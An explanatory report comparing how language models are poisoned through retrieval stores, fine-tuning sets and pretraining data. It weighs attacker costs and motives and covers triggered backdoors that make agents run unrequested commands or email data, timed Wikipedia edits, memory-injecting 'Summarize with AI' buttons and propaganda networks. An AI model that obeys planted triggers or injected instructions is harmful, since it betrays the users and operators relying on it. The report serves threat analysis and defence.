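| Pretraining: Souly and colleagues | 250 | 0.00016–0.0035% of tokens | 420,000 | Gibberish, perplexity up by over 200 | All users who enter the trigger | Nothing about the model | No, only after pretraining |
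| Pretraining: *Agentic Backdoors* | About 500,000 | 0.1% of tokens | 100 million | Unrequested command, 51% per attempt | All requests with a certain file path | A company name in users' file paths | Yes, after post-training |
| Pretraining: Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Not given | 0.1% of tokens | 1 million per comparison (est.) | Preference for a false fact or a product | All users who ask, in any wording | Likely chat formats | Yes, after post-training |

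Most pairs of rows differ in goal as well as route. The only goal researchers have tested on all three routes is making an agent issue a command that nobody asked for. In Phantom, one passage triggered by the name Marilyn Monroe made Llama 3 email the retrieved texts in 64 percent of cases. SilentCall needed about 1,000 fine-tuning examples for a similar upload, and the pretraining attack used about 500,000 documents. The triggers were a name, a date and a file path, all of which can turn up in ordinary use.

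The order of those three counts is probably right, but the size of the gaps is not reliable. The fine-tuning attacker aimed for 90 percent success, a higher rate than the other two attacks reached. The pretraining figure is an amount that worked, not necessarily the minimum. Phantom's passage used an email function already described in the model's instructions, whereas SilentCall had to teach its model an exact command. Phantom's passage also works in only one store, while the poisoned weights go to everyone who uses the model.

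The gap is also wide for a false answer to an ordinary factual question. Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack needed about 300 tokens for each question. Tian and Rizoiu's 100 false passages about the Australian bushfires produced the false claim in fewer than half of the answers. The pretraining attack of Zhang, Rando and colleagues used about a million tokens for each false comparison, as many as PoisonedRAG would need for about 3,300 questions. But the pretraining attack covered every wording and every user. A much smaller dose might also have worked, which would lower the number of questions at which the two attacks need the same number of tokens by the same factor.

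Poisoning a retrieval store and poisoning a fine-tuning set can both let an attacker steal data, but not the same data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attacker who contributes examples to a shared fine-tuning set in order to extract what others contributed. With 100 poisoned examples, the model reproduced about 6 to 7.5 percent of the targeted data nearly word for word, and this share hardly changed as the set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. In many cases, 50 poisoned examples did about as well. Phantom needs only one poisoned passage to make a model repeat confidential text, but that text must be in the few passages the retriever has just fetched. The fine-tuning attack can extract data that no user's question would bring up, so the two budgets are not directly comparable.

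These studies lack the data for several comparisons. None of them measured whether the 250-document gibberish backdoor survives post-training, so it can't fairly be compared with a retrieval attack that worked on a complete system. The smallest amount of poisoned pretraining data that can implant a single false fact is unknown, as is the smallest amount of poisoned fine-tuning data that can change the kind of short factual answer PoisonedRAG targets. Almost all the evidence on broad retrieval attacks comes from attackers who have the retriever's weights. An attacker without them can target single questions with few passages, but the number needed to cover a whole subject is unknown.

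A fair test would use one model and one list of questions with fixed false answers, and plant those answers separately in a retrieval store, a fine-tuning set and a pretraining corpus. Researchers would add poison until 80 percent of the replies were false, record the amount, then repeat the test with ten times as many questions and with several retrieval stores. Pretraining would take the most compute, but the experiments with Pythia suggest that researchers could use less by resuming training from a published checkpoint with the poison mixed in.

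## Where attackers are likely to concentrate effort

Many attackers could produce enough poisoned text for any of these attacks. One person can write five passages in an hour, and a language model can generate 250 documents in about the same time. An attacker choosing between a retrieval store and training data therefore has to weigh other things, such as whether the text will get in, how soon it will take effect, and what he would lose if it were traced to him.

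### The attacker's calculation

These considerations fit into one rough formula:

expected gain = *p*₁ · *p*₂ · *R* · *T* · *v* − *C* − *p*₃ · *L*

Here *p*₁ is the chance that the text gets into the store or corpus, and *p*₂ is the chance that it then changes an answer. *R* is the number of matching questions that users ask per day, *T* is the number of days the effect lasts, and *v* is what one changed answer is worth to the attacker. *C* is the cost of writing and placing the text. The last term, the risk of exposure, is the chance *p*₃ that someone catches the attacker times his loss *L* if that happens.

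Suppose a company wants chatbots to recommend its accounting software. It can put up a web page for one chatbot's search component to find, or try to poison the pretraining data of a model that ten such chatbots use. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Search results of one chatbot | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Matching questions per day | 200 | 2,000 |
| Days the effect lasts | 60 | 365 |
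| Questions within reach | 12,000 | 730,000 |

If the web page has a 25 percent chance of getting into the retrieval store and working, it changes 3,000 answers on average. Poisoned pretraining data reaches about 60 times as many questions, so it would need only a 0.4 percent chance of success to change as many answers on average. Before costs, an attacker can therefore gain as much from an unlikely pretraining attack as from a retrieval attack with a fairly good chance of working.

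The formula leaves out second attempts, which make retrieval a better target. If the page fails, the company finds out within days and can rewrite it. If each version independently had a 25 percent chance, eight versions would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. In pretraining, the company gets one attempt per training run and learns the result only when the developer releases the model, by which time the product may have a different name or price.

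### What it costs to get in

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated the cost of poisoning image datasets that consist only of web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset downloads the images from those addresses, often years after the list was compiled. Some of the domain names have lapsed by then, so an attacker can buy them and put up different images. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01 percent of the 408 million images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year.

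An attacker would probably need far fewer images. When the researchers swapped 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, the model trained on it misclassified the target image 60 percent of the time. However, they had picked images with suitable captions, and those aren't necessarily hosted on the cheapest domains.

The second kind is text from Wikipedia. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but training sets use snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month. The snapshot software processes articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article, and edit the article just before. Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 6.5 percent of such edits would end up in the English snapshot. The figure was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they checked, reaching 25.3 percent in one.

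The researchers expected blocked accounts and edit limits to keep an attacker well below the estimate, which is often quoted as the share of Wikipedia he could poison. At the estimated rate, getting 250 altered articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits, and moderators would probably notice long before he finished. The same snapshots also serve as retrieval stores, as in the PoisonedRAG test on 21 million passages, so a well-timed edit can stay in a store after an editor has corrected the live page.

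The $60 attack has since become harder. The maintainers of six image datasets now publish a hash for each image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if someone changes the file, and the most popular download tool can check it. The check also discards harmless images that site owners have resized or compressed. In one set of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets that came out after the paper's first version had no hashes.

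For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed holding each snapshot back for a day so that editors can catch bad edits. They calculated that editors would revert 90 percent of the vandalism within a day, compared with 50 percent within five minutes.

Hashes don't protect against new web pages that contained poison from the start, and such pages have become easier to write. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) found leftover instructions to a language model in the published articles of an influence campaign. In one set, the model was told to reword an existing article while keeping its substance, and to be positive about Putin. Most of the leftover instructions came from one website, so they don't prove that a language model wrote the whole campaign.

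Meanwhile, many reputable publishers have withdrawn their text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) traced state media through the web crawls that developers use for pretraining. The paper counts public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but separates editorially independent outlets from government-controlled ones. In English crawls, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025.

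Most of the recent rise came after mid-2024, when the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed much less. The researchers attribute this to publishers blocking web crawlers. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, but the 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33 to 82 percent. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, so the shift matters mainly for subjects that few other sites cover.

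### Retrieval works quickly but others can undo it

A web page can change a chatbot's answers as soon as the chatbot's search component can find it. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested this in early 2026 by writing a page on his own little-read website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

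No model could have been pretrained, post-trained and released in that time, so the effect must have come through search. It also outlasted the publicity. During the interview, the host searched for another of Germain's inventions, traffic police who are good at hula-hooping, and Google's summary described the made-up officers as real.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had ever searched for the subject Germain chose, so his page had no genuine competition. A reporter at Business Insider then published a rival ranking with herself on top, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. He thinks other pages had strengthened his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to debunk it. So even on an invented subject, the second attacker needed more than one page.

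An attacker who targets retrieval has to compete with other documents and also depends on the search company, which can change its ranking overnight or drop the poisoned page, forcing the attacker to start again. Many chatbots also link to their sources, which gives an investigator the page's address. A bank or hospital's private store is much harder to poison than the web because the attacker first needs a way to get a document into it.

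Defenders can't rely on lists of bad websites. In *SWARM* (2026), trained coders checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist of propaganda outlets missed most of the pages that supported those narratives, because mainstream sites carried the narratives too. The best language model did fairly well at identifying the supporting pages from their text, but smaller models often mistook a page about a narrative for one that endorsed it.

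### Training data reaches further but the attacker works blind

Poisoned training data affects every product built on the model, including those without search. Users see no link to a suspicious website, and the developer has no passage to delete.

In return, the attacker gives up nearly all control after he publishes. He doesn't know whether a crawler will pick up his pages, whether a filter will discard them, or whether the effect will survive post-training.

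Filtering is a particular problem for attackers who publish in bulk on their own sites. The developers of *TildeOpen*, a model for European languages, removed entire domains from its Russian-language data, including the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes this as the first such filtering in language model training, to the developers' knowledge. They could apply the filter once and take their time, whereas a search engine has to judge new pages every hour. A few hundred pages spread over unrelated sites would be much harder to remove this way.

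The effect also lasts only as long as people use the model. But poisoned pages that are still online when the developer collects data for the next model may get into that one too, without further work by the attacker.

### A seller with one product

A seller has good reason to target retrieval rather than training data. He wants to change the answers to a small set of questions, he wants sales this quarter, and he can check whether his page has worked by asking those questions himself. Few genuine texts contradict the claim that his product is the best of ten, so it is easier to get a model to repeat that claim than one that contradicts a well-known fact.

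Sellers are already getting their own text into AI answers. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44 percent of cases, cited a ranking by a company that had put itself first. He also found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study, and financial advice drawn from sponsored articles. These cases go beyond a demonstration, since companies wrote the pages to make money and the text reached real answers. The harm is unconfirmed because nobody has shown how many people bought something or followed the advice.

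Some sellers target a chatbot's memory instead of competing for search rankings. Microsoft (2026) describes companies that put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. The button opens the user's chatbot with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and tells the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source. If the chatbot saves this, it may favour the company in later conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such requests from 31 companies in links sent by email. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products.

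The poisoned text is a single sentence, but each click reaches only one user. That suits a seller whose customers already visit his website, and free plugins have cut his costs to almost nothing. Microsoft counted attempts, and the researchers don't report how many users clicked or whether anyone received a different recommendation. They say the effect varied between chatbots and over time, and they could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in Microsoft's own assistant.

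These companies also seem to have worried little about exposure, since they used their own names. They probably saw the practice as search engine optimisation, the long-established business of getting websites to rank higher. For such a seller, *p*₃ · *L* in the formula is close to zero, at least until regulators or chatbot companies start to punish the practice.

### A propagandist with many claims

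Propagandists with thousands of claims have a reason to target training data, because the number of passages needed to poison retrieval grows with the number of questions. But many of their claims concern this week's news, which a model that finished training months ago can't have learned, so they need retrieval for those. A single page on the open web can serve both purposes, since it can turn up in search results today and in a training corpus next year.

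This makes it hard to tell which route a campaign is aiming for, as the dispute over the Pravda network shows. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, about 150 sites in the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, all copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network has few human readers. The news site The Decoder cites an estimate of under 1,000 visitors a day for one Pravda site.

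According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, which the group called "LLM grooming". An article by the group's researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes the intent only as "potential".

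A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them a third of the time. News coverage confused retrieval with training. Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet in exile, ran a headline about flooded "training data" but quoted NewsGuard referring to "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy stated as fact that the articles go into the training data of major chatbots.

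Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. On one day in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. How often the chatbots cited these sites depended heavily on the kind of question.

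| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five on details that only Pravda sites reported | 160 | 20 |

The researchers conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search returns whatever exists. This agrees with the retrieval experiments, where competition on the same subject mattered most. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, which suggests that one product's search results also played a part.

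The gap between 5 percent and NewsGuard's 33 percent comes at least partly from differences in method. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. But their own study is small and used only English questions.

It also leaves most of the false answers unexplained. Although 34 answers cited a Pravda site, only four of the 21 that supported a false claim used one as support. The other 17 may have relied on other websites carrying the same story, which *SWARM* suggests are common, on something the model learned in training, or on nothing. Asking the same questions with search switched off would be a simple way to find out, because any false claim a model still repeated couldn't have come from search.

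A data void doesn't rule out intent either. Someone who publishes about 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids with or without looking for them, and Lawfare argues that accidental exposure and deliberate attempts both occur. The evidence supports calling the Pravda network an attempt to influence answers, with a small measured effect through search. Nobody has confirmed an effect through training.

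The network's 3.6 million articles far exceed the budget of 250 documents, but that budget is for a backdoor with a trigger. At an assumed 500 tokens each, the articles total 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.016 percent of an 11-trillion-token corpus. On a subject as widely reported as the war in Ukraine, they would compete with many genuine ones.

Government media seem to influence models through training when there is enough of the text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies. When asked about governments, models answered more favourably in the languages of countries with little media freedom than in those of countries with more. The researchers note that this is only a correlation, but they also found state-coordinated Chinese articles in training corpora and showed that further training on them made a model more favourable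 to the Chinese government.

Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in a multilingual training corpus, and that controlled outlets published more than half of those. Controlled media therefore account for about a tenth of the Uyghur text, compared with less than 0.2 percent of the English text in 2025. Most of this text was probably written for citizens, not for language models, but it still shows that a propagandist could expect to give models a general slant through training data in a language with little other text.

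The same articles can also influence answers through retrieval. When Li and colleagues had a system answer questions about territorial disputes using one country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners. A government with a large English-language news service can therefore influence answers without waiting for a new model to be trained.

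### An intruder who wants a hidden behaviour

An attacker who wants an agent to leak a password may need only one success, so staying hidden until the right moment matters more than wide reach. A poisoned passage in a retrieval store suits this goal poorly, because anyone who reads the store can find and delete it. A backdoor in the weights leaves no such text in the finished model.

Pretraining is still an awkward way to plant a backdoor. The only backdoor known to have survived full post-training used about 500,000 documents, and an attacker could not have tested it before the model's release. Fine-tuning needs far fewer examples, but a contractor who submits a thousand poisoned ones does so under his own name. An attacker who publishes a poisoned model himself can test the backdoor as often as he likes beforehand, but he then has to persuade people to use a model from an unknown source.

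Hidden instructions can also be stored outside the model's weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other places, including an agent's saved memory, its startup files, and the plugins and tool descriptions it loads. An instruction in any of these can stay dormant until a trigger appears, even though the model itself is clean. Many attackers will probably find it easier to get a malicious plugin into one company's agent than to get text into a training corpus. In every case, the damage depends on what the agent is permitted to do, such as whether it can delete files.

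Matsuoka also grades the evidence for such attacks, from controlled experiments through odd behaviour in real systems to confirmed compromises. He studied a sequence in which a hidden instruction spreads to many agents, a trigger activates it and the agents cause serious damage. Researchers have built most parts of this sequence in the laboratory, but he found no public case of the whole sequence in evidence up to 5 August 2026.

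There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a released model through pretraining data. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that no one has done it, because a good backdoor has no visible effect until someone enters the trigger, and developers rarely let outsiders search their training data.

### Access and motive may matter more than the budget

An attack that needs only a small budget may still be unlikely, because an attacker may have no way in, may expect to be caught or may have nothing to gain. The image attack supports this. It had been possible for years, for less than the price of a restaurant meal for two, when Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of it. They checked two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only match belonged to a company that buys lapsed domains to show advertisements on them.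 Few people gain anything from mistakes made by a stranger's image classifier.

Commercial manipulation of chatbots differs in both respects, because anyone can publish a web page and a company gains directly from a recommendation. If it took 50 pages instead of one, many companies would still write them, since they already pay for far more text to rank in ordinary search. The spread of these attempts is therefore only weak evidence that companies make them because so few pages are needed.

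The same goes for pretraining. At its 2024 rate, the Pravda network publishes 250 articles in less than 40 minutes, so the number of documents needed is very unlikely to be what stops a group of that size from planting a backdoor. The network may have no use for one, since propaganda has to influence people who don't know the trigger. For attackers like these, an easy way to check whether the poisoning worked before the model is released would probably matter more than a tenfold change in the number of documents needed.

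Retrieval attacks are also overrepresented in the record of incidents because they are easier to confirm than pretraining attacks. A reporter can find a manipulated search answer in an afternoon by asking a question and following the link. To confirm a pretraining backdoor, an investigator would need the trigger, the training data or a confession. Even if attackers had used both routes equally often since 2023, most known cases would involve retrieval.
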